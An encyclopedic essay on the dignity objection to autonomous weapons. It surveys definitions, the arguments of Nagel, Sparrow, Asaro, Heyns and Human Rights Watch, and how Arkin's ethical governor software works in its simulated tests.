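# Moral emotions in autonomous weapons: respect, dignity and the case against machines that kill

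## What autonomous weapons, moral emotions, respect and dignity are

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners have sought a ban since the early 2010s, and states have discussed these weapons under a United Nations convention in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on binding rules. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) sorts the objections into three groups: doubts that such weapons can obey the laws of war, claims that a human must exercise judgement before anyone is killed, and fears that the weapons will make wars more likely. The dignity objection belongs to the second group. It holds that killing by autonomous weapon wrongs the target because the decision involves no respect for that person, and it would apply even if the weapon never hit the wrong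 person. Some engineers have replied that they can build the missing restraint, guilt or regard for dignity into the machine.

### Autonomous weapons

Most writers start from the US Defense Department's definition. In Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, the department describes a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The definition expressly covers weapons that an operator supervises, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. The revision changed "human operator" to "operator", though Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department still defines an operator as a person. The wording may change again, since the president ordered an update within 90 days in the White House's *National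 Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

This definition depends on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not on the weapon's technical sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress. The Service adds that there is no internationally agreed definition. A fairly crude gun that fires at whatever moves counts as an autonomous weapon, with or without artificial intelligence, while a remotely piloted drone with very advanced electronics does not, because a person picks the target and fires. The person who switches on an autonomous weapon may therefore not know which target it will strike, or when or where, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews, and this matters a good deal for the argument about respect.

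An autonomous weapon need not be a single object. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), written for the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the definition to include the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs a whole force of drones. In their view, this software makes the lethal decision and the drone only carries it out.

In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) uses a stricter definition. Like the Defense Department, he requires that people can task the weapon with identifying possible targets and choosing which to attack, without human oversight. He also requires the weapon to be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what or whom it will attack, and why. This second condition is meant to exclude merely automatic systems such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming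 missiles. We can explain what Phalanx does without guessing at reasons, but Sparrow thinks we may struggle to explain the behaviour of a weapon that runs on machine learning without talking as if it had reasons.

Sparrow places all autonomous weapons on a range from the antipersonnel mine, which goes off when a pressure sensor registers a weight, to a moral agent, a being with free will who answers for its own actions. The interesting cases lie between the two. If autonomous weapons are only elaborate landmines, he remarks, it is hard to see why they cause such concern, and if a weapon needs human capacities to count as autonomous, there is nothing yet to worry about.

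A more common scale classifies weapons by the human's place in the decision "loop". The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) distinguishes weapons that cannot work without a person (in the loop), weapons that do some of the work while a person keeps a crucial part (on the loop), and weapons that select and attack targets by themselves (out of the loop). Above these it places a hypothetical machine with something like moral agency. The entry concedes that the middle of the scale is blurred. For example, a sentry gun that fires at anything moving has an off switch, and it is debatable whether the switch keeps a human on the loop. The entry also counts Phalanx as out of the loop, whereas Sparrow wants it left out. That disagreement matters little for the dignity objection, because Phalanx targets missiles and the objection applies only when the target is human.

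### The rules of war

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds an attacker whatever the weapon. Four of its ideas recur throughout the debate.

- Distinction: soldiers may aim attacks only at combatants and military objects.
- Proportionality: they may not attack where the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage.
- Military necessity: force must serve a legitimate military aim.
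- *Hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight"): nobody may attack a person who has surrendered, or whom wounds or capture have taken out of the fighting.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has designed an "ethical governor", a software component that checks a proposed attack against coded versions of these rules and blocks it if it breaks them. But applying the rules takes more than recognising objects. Sparrow observes that men in many current conflict zones carry weapons as a matter of honour, so carrying a rifle does not make someone a combatant. A tank may be a retired one in a playground for children to climb on.

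Proportionality is harder still. Sharkey reports that the roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguished an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. Software might solve the easy problem by choosing the munition likely to kill the fewest children in a strike near a school. The hard problem is deciding whether the military gain justifies any strike near the school. Sparrow writes that the answer depends partly on what the attack is for, whether other means could achieve the same end, and whether the chance will come again.

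None of the four rules explicitly mentions the attacker's feelings or attitude. A machine might in principle follow all of them without feeling anything, and the dignity objection is aimed at such a machine.

### Moral emotions

Most emotions respond to what happens to oneself. *The Moral Emotions*, by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2003), provisionally defines moral emotions as those linked to the interests or welfare of society as a whole, or at least of people other than the person who has them. Haidt looks for two features. The emotion arises easily even when the person has no stake in the event, as when someone reads of an injustice done to strangers, and it inclines the person to help others or uphold the social order. Both features come in degrees, so there is no sharp border between moral and other emotions. Fear scores low on the first, because people mostly fear for themselves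 and those close to them.

Haidt groups the main moral emotions into four families. The other-condemning emotions are contempt, anger and disgust, such as a newspaper reader's anger at a massacre in a distant country. The self-conscious emotions are shame, embarrassment and guilt, such as the guilt an artillery officer feels on learning that her shell killed a family. The other-suffering family contains only compassion, which a photograph of an injured child can evoke. The other-praising emotions are gratitude and elevation. Elevation is the uplift people feel at someone else's goodness, for example when they hear of a medic who treated the wounded of both sides.

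Haidt insists that emotions that lead to shaming, ostracism and even murderous vengeance are as much a part of human moral life as sympathy. In an experiment he cites, he and John Sabini showed people film clips of injustice and asked them to rate alternative endings. Participants were unsatisfied when the victim accepted the loss and forgave the wrongdoer. They preferred endings in which the wrongdoer suffered, knew why, and if possible was humiliated in public. This complicates any simple proposal to give weapons moral emotions, since a weapon with the full set would have contempt and a desire for revenge.

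Arkin proposes giving robots only some of the moral emotions. *Moral Emotions for Robots* adopts Haidt's list and describes software that models guilt, with compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse as later additions for robots that care for children and the elderly. He would rather leave out anger. Sparrow reports that Arkin counts a robot's freedom from fear and anger among its advantages over soldiers. The proposal therefore keeps the emotions that restrain people and drops at least one that drives them to attack.

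It also leaves open what it means to have an emotion. Haidt notes that psychologists often break an emotion down into parts: the event that sets it off, a facial expression, a change in the body, a conscious experience, and a tendency to act. An engineer can copy some of these without the rest. A functional emotion is an internal state that changes behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not anything is felt, while a felt emotion is consciously experienced. The "ethical adaptor" by Arkin and his colleague Patrick Ulam implements functional guilt by raising a guilt variable after unexpected harm and switching weapons off as the variable grows. Arkin's account of this guilt focuses on how it changes the robot's behaviour.

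Haidt's taxonomy does not settle whether an unfelt state with the same triggers and effects on behaviour as guilt is guilt or only resembles it. He classifies the moral emotions by what triggers them and what they incline people to do, not by how they feel, which might seem to favour the engineers. But he was classifying human emotions, which people already feel.

### Respect

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall drew the standard distinction in "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977), starting from a puzzle. People believe that everyone deserves respect simply as a person, but also that some people deserve more respect than others and that a person can fail to deserve it. If respect is a single attitude, these beliefs conflict.

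Darwall argues that the word "respect" covers two attitudes. Recognition respect means giving something, such as a law or another person's feelings, due weight when deciding what to do. Recognition respect for people as such means giving due weight to their standing as persons. Everyone has that standing equally, so we owe everyone this respect equally. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character or of how well they do something. People deserve it to different degrees, and a cruel man may deserve none.

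Suppose a soldier guards a captured enemy who has murdered villagers. The guard may think the prisoner vile and have no appraisal respect for him. But the guard still owes him recognition respect, and shows it by treating the prisoner's standing as a person as a reason not to shoot him. The dignity objection to autonomous weapons concerns only recognition respect.

Recognition respect concerns how a decision is reached, so a harmless result is not enough for it. A child who is too light to set off a mine is unharmed, but not because of any respect. It is harder to say whether a program shows respect if it gives numerical weight to a person's protected status before releasing a missile, and people who accept Darwall's definition can disagree about this.

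### Dignity

Dignity is a person's worth or standing, and respect is a response to it. Because dignity is a status, not an emotion, an engineer could not model it alongside guilt and compassion, but could try to model a response to it, such as respect.

The most influential account of dignity is Immanuel Kant's. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that things of value have either a price or a dignity. Anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while what has dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. He thought dignity came from autonomy, by which he meant a rational being's capacity to give itself the moral law. An autonomous weapon is autonomous only in the engineering sense that it runs without a human operator, so the word "autonomous" is not evidence for or against its having moral standing.

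Kant's idea that a person's worth has no equivalent is hard to reconcile with war in general, because a commander who applies the rule of proportionality weighs expected deaths against military gain. This difficulty arises whether a bomber crew or a robot carries out the attack.

The word "dignity" has other uses, which Sharkey surveys. People say that concentration camp guards robbed prisoners of their dignity, but also that every prisoner had a dignity nobody could take away. Sharkey resolves this paradox by separating an inviolable dignity, which belongs to human beings as such, from forms that a person can have more or less of, such as rank or honourable conduct under pressure. She also reports Jeremy Waldron's view that modern dignity is an old noble rank which we now try to extend to everyone. Using a weapon on someone can fail to honour their dignity in Kant's sense but cannot remove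 it. But humiliation, or months of dread under armed machines, might well damage dignity in one of the variable senses.

"Giving a robot dignity" can therefore mean two things. It can mean making the robot honour people's dignity, as Arkin intends when he hopes that artificial compassion will help preserve human dignity in the care of children and the old. It can also mean giving the robot a dignity of its own, so that people owe it respect. Sending it to be destroyed in place of a soldier would then wrong it. On Kant's account, a robot could have this dignity only if it were a rational being that gives itself the moral law, which would put it at the far end of Sparrow's range.

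The debate about autonomous weapons is almost entirely about the dignity of people. In Sharkey's survey, the dignity at stake may be that of the person attacked, nearby civilians, the citizens in whose name the attack takes place, or sometimes humanity as a whole. The robot's own standing comes up at one point, as something it lacks. Sharkey reports Ariadna Pop's suggestion that, if dignity is understood as rank, one could argue that being killed by a lesser entity is an affront. Pop added that the critics do not argue this way.

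### The positions and what divides them

Critics who make the dignity objection say that a machine without respect wrongs the people it kills, however accurate it is. Arkin replies that engineers can build restraint, guilt and regard for dignity as functions. Sharkey grants that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity but denies that they are unique in this, and others think that weapons should not have moral emotions at all. They disagree about whether respect must be felt or only acted on, whether the machine or its commander does the killing, whether human soldiers show the respect that machines lack, and whether public revulsion can support a legal ban. Revulsion might support a ban through the Martens clause, a treaty provision under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience apply where no specific rule does.

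## The objection that a machine cannot respect the person it kills

Sparrow builds his version of the dignity objection on *War and Massacre* (1972), an essay by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel wrote it during the Vietnam War to explain why some acts of war are wrong even when they would save lives. A commander may believe that torturing a prisoner would prevent a disaster, or that obliterating one village would end a campaign of terrorism, and still suspect that he ought not to do it.

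Nagel traces the conflict to two ways of thinking. Utilitarians choose the act with the least bad outcome, while absolutists consider what they would be doing to people and rule out some acts whatever the benefit. Absolutists still care about saving lives, but they may use only permitted means. Nagel writes that absolutism requires people to avoid committing murder whatever the consequences, but does not require them to prevent murder by any means necessary, so a person may not commit one murder even to stop ten others.

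### Nagel's principle

Nagel holds that war is a relation between persons, and that anyone who treats a person with hostility must be able to justify it by something about that person. In his example, a passenger who thinks a taxi driver has overcharged him may argue about the fare, but he may not mock the driver's accent or flatten one of his tyres, because the accent and the tyres have nothing to do with the dispute.

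This rests on a principle that Nagel says he can state only roughly. Whatever one person intentionally does to another "must be aimed at him as a subject", meaning someone with his own point of view who can take in what others do to him. The act should express an attitude to that person and not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. Without this, Nagel writes, violence becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation".

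The principle permits a good deal of killing. Suppose a man is throwing hand grenades at a machine-gun post. According to Nagel, the gunner who shoots him treats him as a human being, because the gunner is responding to the threat that this man poses. If the gunner instead shot the man's wife and children, who are standing nearby, to distract him, the gunner would be using them as mere means, even if doing so let him capture the man alive.

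Nagel tentatively suggests asking whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim himself. A soldier with a bayonet can say "It's either you or me." A torturer cannot tell his prisoner that he has to pull out the prisoner's fingernails because the names of his confederates are essential, and nobody could have told the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government a reason to surrender. These reasons are justifications to the world at large. Nagel admits that the idea needs much more work and that a utilitarian would happily offer the victim such reasons.

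### Sparrow's step from Nagel to machines

Sparrow turns to Nagel after conceding that machines may become very reliable at finding lawful targets in certain settings, such as submarine warfare, air combat and attacks on tanks in a closed-off area. An objection to autonomous weapons in those settings therefore needs a basis other than the risk of hitting the wrong people.

His argument depends on the view that soldiers who apply the rules of distinction and proportionality acknowledge other people's humanity as well as determine whom they may kill. A rifleman who asks himself whether a distant figure is a combatant is allowing that the figure might have a right not to be attacked. Sparrow describes this as a relationship between members of what Kant called the kingdom of ends, a community of persons who recognise one another's worth. On his account, killing in war is compatible with respect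 only within that relationship.

A relationship between agents needs an agent on each side, but when an autonomous weapon selects a man and fires, only the target is a person. Sparrow writes that in some fundamental sense no one decides whether the target should live or die, and this absence of a human intention seems to him profoundly disrespectful. The intention is still missing no matter how well the weapon distinguishes combatants from civilians.

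The argument uses only part of Nagel's principle. A machine could aim at the right target, shooting the grenade thrower because he is throwing grenades and leaving his family alone, but it would have no attitude towards him. Nagel was writing about human attackers and had no reason to ask whether well-aimed force with no attitude behind it would satisfy his principle. Sparrow assumes that it would not. He also says that the argument is strongest if the machine, rather than the officer who launched it, does the killing, and he doubts that this is true of every such weapon.

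### Asaro: a human has to decide

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with Sparrow, Noel Sharkey and Jürgen Altmann. His version of the objection does not depend on Nagel. Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that, in each use of force, nobody may take a human life without an informed and considered human decision about that life.

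Asaro locates the decision in what the US Air Force calls the kill chain, which has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. He calls a weapon system autonomous if it automates either the "target" or the "engage" step without direct human control. The person who decides at those steps must have time to think, proper training, good information and responsibility for the result. Otherwise, an army could sit a poorly trained recruit in front of a screen that lists targets and have him press a button to approve each one, and he might be no better than an automaton.

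Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. He answers the moral question largely by drawing on law. Applying the rules of war takes interpretation, as he shows with the Red Cross guidance on when a civilian becomes a lawful target by taking part in the fighting. The civilian's act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. Deciding whether a particular farmer with a truck meets those conditions means judging causes, intentions and local circumstances. Judging proportionality also takes interpretation, because neither lives nor military objectives have a fixed value. In Asaro's view, the law therefore imposes a duty to consider the cost in lives, and a machine would not fulfil that duty even if it produced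 the right answer. He compares this with a trial, where the accused has a right to have people question whether a rule fits the case, and he would not replace the judge with software however well it performed.

The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had complained that the demand for a human decision-maker is a bare moral principle, which people either accept or do not. Asaro replies that the demand is already implicit in the law. His evidence shows that the law addresses human beings and presupposes human judgement. It is weaker evidence that the law requires a human being, since all fighters were human when the Geneva Conventions were drafted in 1949. To establish that requirement, Asaro needs the moral claim that a life is owed someone's consideration, which is the claim that Anderson and Waxman called a bare moral principle.

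### Heyns: an object with nobody to appeal to

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, brought the objection to the United Nations in 2013 as its Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He argued that machines should not have power over life and death because they "lack morality and mortality". JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quoted the remark, but its headline overstated his demand, since he had asked states for a moratorium. He told the Human Rights Council that taking any life deserves at least some deliberation. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* reported that he used the phrase "mechanical slaughter" to describe war without reflection.

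Heyns (2017) gave the fuller argument four years later, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*. He asks first whether machines can choose targets properly and then whether they should do so even if they can. On the second question he agrees with Asaro about deliberation and also cites Nagel, but he adds that a person whom an autonomous weapon attacks becomes an object for destruction, a string of ones and zeros in the calculations of something that does not think. The target has no way, "futile or not", of appealing to the humanity of the enemy.

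The words "futile or not" matter because Heyns concedes that in modern war the target seldom has a real chance to appeal to anyone. He claims only that the hope has never been completely eliminated. He thinks that legally allowing machines to kill would eliminate it, and that knowing one might die that way affects the dignity of people who are still alive.

Heyns also objects that the decision to kill comes too early. Those who program or activate a fully autonomous weapon make it in the abstract, without knowing the facts that will hold when the weapon fires. He compares this to a mandatory death sentence. Many lawyers hold that a legislature violates the right to life if it requires judges to sentence to death everyone convicted of a certain crime, because a judge has to consider the particular case. A mandatory sentence can wrong a prisoner even if a judge free to choose the sentence would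 also have chosen death. Heyns also cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because this would violate the dignity of those on board.

Neither case fully matches killing in war. A convicted prisoner is helpless and the court has months to decide, whereas a soldier may be shooting back, and Heyns himself notes that decisions in war respond to an emergency. The German ruling concerned innocent airline passengers, so it offers little guidance on enemy soldiers. The death-penalty case is more useful because it shows that a person can have a complaint about how others decided on his death even when he has none about the outcome.

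Heyns is less strict than Asaro. He wants deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before every shot. In one of his examples, a military commander is inside a building with civilians. Bombing the building might be lawful, but a weapon that could enter it, find the commander and attack only him would spare the others. Heyns thinks this could count as meaningful human control if a person had chosen the target, the space was confined and the weapon struck soon after its release. He objects to weapons over which no such control remains.

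### Human Rights Watch: compassion and the value of a life

Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from its launch in April 2013, according to the organisation's *Shaking the Foundations*. Human Rights Watch and Bonnie Docherty, an arms lawyer there, object to autonomous weapons on the grounds that a machine has no compassion and cannot grasp the value of a life.

Compassion matters first because it stops people from killing when the law would let them. Heyns makes the same point with the story of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns writes that an attack by a human being has to pass two barriers. It must be lawful, and a person must also think it necessary and warranted in that case, but an autonomous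 weapon removes this second barrier.

So far the argument concerns how many people die, and an engineer could try to answer it by programming a weapon to hold its fire more often than the law requires. But this would not address the claim that a machine cannot understand the importance of life, because a program can assign a very large number to a human life and still have nothing at stake when that life ends. Heyns grants that some human beings do not understand the importance of life either, but he asserts without argument that machines, by their nature, never can. Engineers who want to build moral emotions into weapons have an interest in disputing this.

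### The objection in numbered steps

The critics share most of an argument and disagree about one step in it.

1. Everyone keeps their standing as a person in war, including enemy combatants whom the law allows soldiers to kill.
2. Killing a person intentionally wrongs that person unless the decision to kill gives their standing its due weight.
3. A decision gives that standing its due weight only if it meets a further condition:
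   - for Sparrow, following Nagel, whoever decides must relate to the target as one person to another;
   - for Asaro, an informed and responsible human being must consider that particular use of force;
   - for Heyns, the target must remain an individual whom someone might spare, and not become an object of calculation;
   - for Human Rights Watch and Docherty, whoever decides must be capable of compassion and grasp the value of a life.
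4. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a person, the machine makes the decision to kill that person.
5. A machine's decision cannot meet the condition in premise 3.
6. Therefore killing by autonomous weapon wrongs the target, even when the attack is lawful and accurate.

Each version words premise 3 differently, and the wording affects how easily someone can attack the rest of the argument. On Asaro's wording, premise 5 is true by definition, because a machine is not a human being, so no progress in engineering could make it false. But he then has to explain why being human should matter so much. On the wording of Human Rights Watch, it is easy to see why the missing quality matters, but premise 5 becomes a claim about what machines can be like, and a machine with real compassion would refute it. Sparrow's wording is between these two, since he allows that an artificial intelligence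 might one day be a moral agent.

Sparrow's argument depends most on premise 4. If the weapon is only a tool, the officer who launched it made the decision, and the officer is a person. This is less of a problem for Asaro, who can still ask whether the officer considered that particular use of force. Premises 3 and 5 leave open whether a decision-maker must feel respect or only act on it.

### Why better accuracy does not answer it

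Arkin's best-known argument for autonomous weapons is that they could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Sparrow denies that soldiers' performance is the right standard, even for mistakes. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, he cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others in his position kill three. Each of those civilians had a claim not to be killed negligently, and the comparison works only for someone who cares only about the total.

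The dignity objection goes further, because it applies even when the weapon makes no mistakes. Accuracy affects which people a weapon kills and how many, but premise 3 is about how the decision to kill them is made. A classifier that improves from 90 to 100 per cent correct still does not deliberate or relate to anyone as a person. If software can tell civilians from combatants more reliably than a soldier can, Asaro would give it to the soldier as an aid and leave the decision to him. This removes much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and respect, though it does not help where combat is too fast for a human decision or the enemy has jammed the radio link.

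Heyns admits that in those cases the objection could mean forgoing fully autonomous weapons that would spare many civilians. He asks whether anyone who believes in human rights should do that for the sake of something as vague as dignity. He answers that people already give up some safety to protect dignity. They forbid torture even where it might save lives, and they limit mass surveillance even where it would expose terrorist plots. In the *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect* (2016), Sparrow gives the example of firebombing an enemy kindergarten to shorten a war, which would be wrong even if it saved lives overall.

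These examples show that some methods are wrong however many lives they save, but not that autonomous weapons are among those methods. Firebombing a kindergarten means deliberately killing children, whereas the weapon in question kills soldiers, who are already lawful targets. Heyns softens the dilemma by adding that machines will still make errors for which nobody may be accountable, but that brings back problems he had agreed to set aside. Without those problems, his position is that some civilians may die who could have lived, because saving them would require a kind of killing that no one should carry out.

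The civilians might prefer the machines. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's operations, which were far more destructive. Drones have human pilots, but people could prefer autonomous weapons for the same reason. Sparrow replies that such consent is close to coerced, since these people are choosing between two dangers that others have imposed on them and they may have done nothing to bring about. He seems right that their preference does not make the attack permissible. But it does show that the people at risk may care more about staying alive than about how an attacker makes decisions.

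Nagel's test suggests a different answer to the argument from accuracy. An officer might tell an enemy soldier that a machine will choose whether to kill him because machines kill fewer bystanders. This is a good reason to give to the bystanders, and perhaps to the world. But it is not about the soldier, so it does not justify the decision to him in the way Nagel requires. Nagel does not think that absolute limits can always hold. He allows that in extreme circumstances, such as when a weaker side faces annihilation, a person may have no choice but to do something terrible, but he insists that this does not make it all right. Someone who accepts the dignity objection could likewise believe that a desperate state might have no choice but to use autonomous weapons and would still wrong the people they killed.

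### Why it covers enemy soldiers

Objections about accuracy concern harm to civilians and others whom soldiers may not attack. The dignity objection also applies to enemy combatants, who may be the only people killed in a perfectly accurate attack.

In war, Nagel argues, "innocent" means currently harmless. A conscript who bears no one ill will is a lawful target while he drives a tank towards the enemy, but a hairdresser at home who supports his government's evil policies is not. The conscript is liable to attack because of what he is doing, and he has done nothing to forfeit his standing as a person. That standing limits how the enemy may kill him. Flamethrowers and dumdum bullets do far more damage than it takes to stop a soldier, and so, Nagel writes, they attack the man and not just the soldier. Heyns argues in legal terms that someone who has lost the law's protection from attack keeps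 his other rights, including the right to dignity.

Nagel's principle concerns what people intentionally do to one another, which he distinguishes from what merely happens to someone as a result. A version of the objection that follows him closely therefore applies more clearly to a soldier the weapon targets than to a civilian killed as a side effect. Heyns disagrees, and thinks bystanders are even more plainly treated as objects.

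### A lawful killing

In one hypothetical case, a sergeant is guarding an ammunition depot at night, in uniform, armed and awake. Six hours earlier, an enemy officer sent an autonomous aircraft to attack any soldiers it found in a valley twenty kilometres wide, which civilians had left after a warning. The officer has had no contact with the aircraft since. It detects the sergeant, correctly classifies him as a soldier, checks that nobody else is near and fires. He dies instantly and painlessly, without knowing the aircraft was there.

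The attack broke none of the rules of distinction, proportionality or military necessity, and the sergeant was not *hors de combat*. A human sniper with the same view could lawfully have killed him. The objector accepts all this and still says that the sergeant was wronged.

When Sparrow treats the machine as the killer, his objection is that nobody stood in any relation to the sergeant at the moment that settled whether he would live. Asaro would say that no one considered this use of force, because the officer had considered only a valley. On Heyns's account, the officer condemned a category of people six hours in advance, the sergeant died as a member of it, and nobody was in a position to decide that he need not die that night. Human Rights Watch would point out that the machine could not have felt pity for him or understood what it meant to end his life.

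Small changes to the story show how the objections differ. Suppose the aircraft had sent its picture to a trained officer, who studied it for a minute and approved the shot. The sergeant would still die, but Asaro's objection would disappear, and very probably the others would too. If the officer had had two seconds and forty pictures to approve, Asaro would still object. Now suppose instead that the aircraft acted alone but somehow had real compassion and fired with regret. That might satisfy Human Rights Watch, but it would not satisfy Asaro.

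All of them face the hard question of what the sergeant lost. He was no worse off than if the sniper had shot him, and he never knew enough to hope or to despair. The objector has to say that one can wrong a person without leaving him worse off. This view has some support in the law of war, which, as Heyns notes, protects the dignity of the dead, even though a soldier who mutilates a corpse causes it no suffering. But someone who believes that only harm can wrong a person will reject premise 2, and will see nothing in the sergeant's death to object to beyond the war itself.

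## The proposal that weapons enforce the law of war on themselves

The hypothetical aircraft that killed the sergeant followed every rule of war. Ronald Arkin and his students at Georgia Tech designed software meant to make a real weapon do the same. Their ethical governor addresses unlawful killing. Its design also matters to the complaint that a lawful killing lacked respect, because it determines what can count in the machine as a reason to spare someone.

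### Arkin's hypothesis

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin proposes that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. He does not expect them to be perfect. If they broke the rules less often than soldiers, fewer civilians would die, and he thinks this is reason enough to pursue the research.

One of his reasons is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot first, because waiting could get him killed, but a commander can let a robot wait and risk losing it. Robots could also carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls. Designers can leave out the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit crimes. Before firing, a robot could combine information from many remote sensors and intelligence sources faster than any person.

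Arkin gives two less familiar reasons. The first is that robots need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. This tendency may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The second is that robots serving alongside soldiers could watch how everyone behaved and report crimes, which might deter some of them.

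Several of these reasons apply equally to remotely piloted machines. A drone pilot is in no danger, a remotely piloted robot can carry the same sensors, and a robot needs no weapon to report a crime. Autonomy does have an advantage in speed, because a person who has to approve each shot slows the machine down, and in freedom from anger, because a drone pilot can be angry. Arkin backs his low opinion of soldiers with surveys and histories of their misconduct, but his case for the machines depends mostly on technology he expects to arrive.

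### How the ethical governor works

The ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor, a device that kept a steam engine running within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a "bolt-on" component between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. It must prevent the robot from carrying out any lethal response that would be unethical. If the software proposes one, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response, which means doing nothing.

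The checks run only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, the mission has military necessity and someone has accepted responsibility. They go in this order:

1. **Evidence.** The software turns sensor readings, mission data and the proposed attack into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". If the robot is not certain enough of what the target is, it may not attack, though it can manoeuvre to find out more.
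2. **Prohibitions.** The software compares these statements with every active prohibition. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the mission's rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire. All of them must come out false, and a single true one blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies him as a noncombatant and tells friendly troops to take him prisoner.
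3. **Obligations.** These come only from the rules of engagement, and at least one must come out true. If none does, the robot holds its fire even though the law would let it attack.
4. **Proportionality.** The software searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of harm to civilians and buildings.
5. **Release or suppression.** A gate called the lethality permitter passes the attack to the weapons or blocks it. If it blocks the attack, the software reports which rule was responsible.

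An attack reaches the proportionality search only if none of the prohibitions F₁ to Fₘ applies and at least one of the obligations O₁ to Oₙ does. In logical notation, this condition is ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ).

The obligation check makes the governor stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that no order requires. But when an order applies, the governor's design provides no way to spare a lawful target out of mercy. Franz Stigler, the German pilot in Heyns's story, spared a crippled bomber that he could lawfully have shot down. An autonomous fighter with a governor, ordered to engage enemy bombers, would have attacked it unless someone had coded a prohibition that covered the case.

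The proportionality search follows the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to avoid aiming at civilians and also to try to reduce the harm they expect to cause them. The prototype starts with the most effective weapon and tests each position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage from the rest, and keeps the position with the lowest total. It then checks that total against a table of limits based on the target's military necessity, which is rated from 1 to 5. The table allows no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. If the expected harm exceeds the limit, the software tries a less effective weapon, and it suppresses the attack if none is left to try.

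The search therefore stops at the first acceptable weapon, which may not be the least harmful one. Suppose a bomb would probably kill one bystander and a less effective missile would kill none. If one death is within the limit, the software picks the bomb.

People can overrule the governor, either to stop an attack or to allow one. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that an operator would have something like a big red button for stopping an attack. If the governor blocked an attack and the operator insisted on it, two people would have to sign off, and military lawyers would receive a message so they could review the case afterwards.

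### The funeral and the taxi

Arkin's team tested the governor only in simulation. In the test they describe, which they modelled loosely on a real event, a drone flies a set route with permission to attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside marked kill zones. In one zone it finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. The drone's controller proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy it identifies.

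The governor then compiles its evidence: the drone has identified the target, which is a group of soldiers inside the kill zone and near a cultural landmark. One prohibition applies whenever an identified target is close to a cultural landmark, and the designers had classed the cemetery as one, so the governor blocks the attack and tells the human commander why.

The outcome is humane, but the soldiers' mourning is not part of the reason for it. The evidence does not include the fact that they are burying someone. This prohibition would have protected them even if they had been loading mortars among the graves, but not if they had held the funeral in an open field.

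An engineer could add a rule against attacking funerals, and a human officer might also hold fire only because his rulebook protects cemeteries. But the officer could also see men grieving on the screen and decide that he did not want to kill them there. Human Rights Watch and Heyns value this possibility, which a rule about landmarks does not reproduce.

A second simulation puts an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The software rejects release positions that would damage either building. It finds a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permits the attack because the target is important enough to allow limited collateral damage. Here the software accounts for people, but only as a number to keep low. Heyns's complaint that targets become ones and zeros fits the taxi passengers quite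 well, although human planners also add up expected deaths.

### What the machine has to recognise

Arkin and colleagues assume that a robot can distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones and report its degree of certainty. They admit that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations, but they believe machines will eventually do it better than people.

The governor can only check the evidence it receives, so the proposal rests on the large assumption that this evidence is accurate. Sparrow points out that a weapon that targets armed men must distinguish an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. If the vision software mistakes a plumber for a rifleman, the governor may detect no violation and permit the attack, even though its logic worked as designed.

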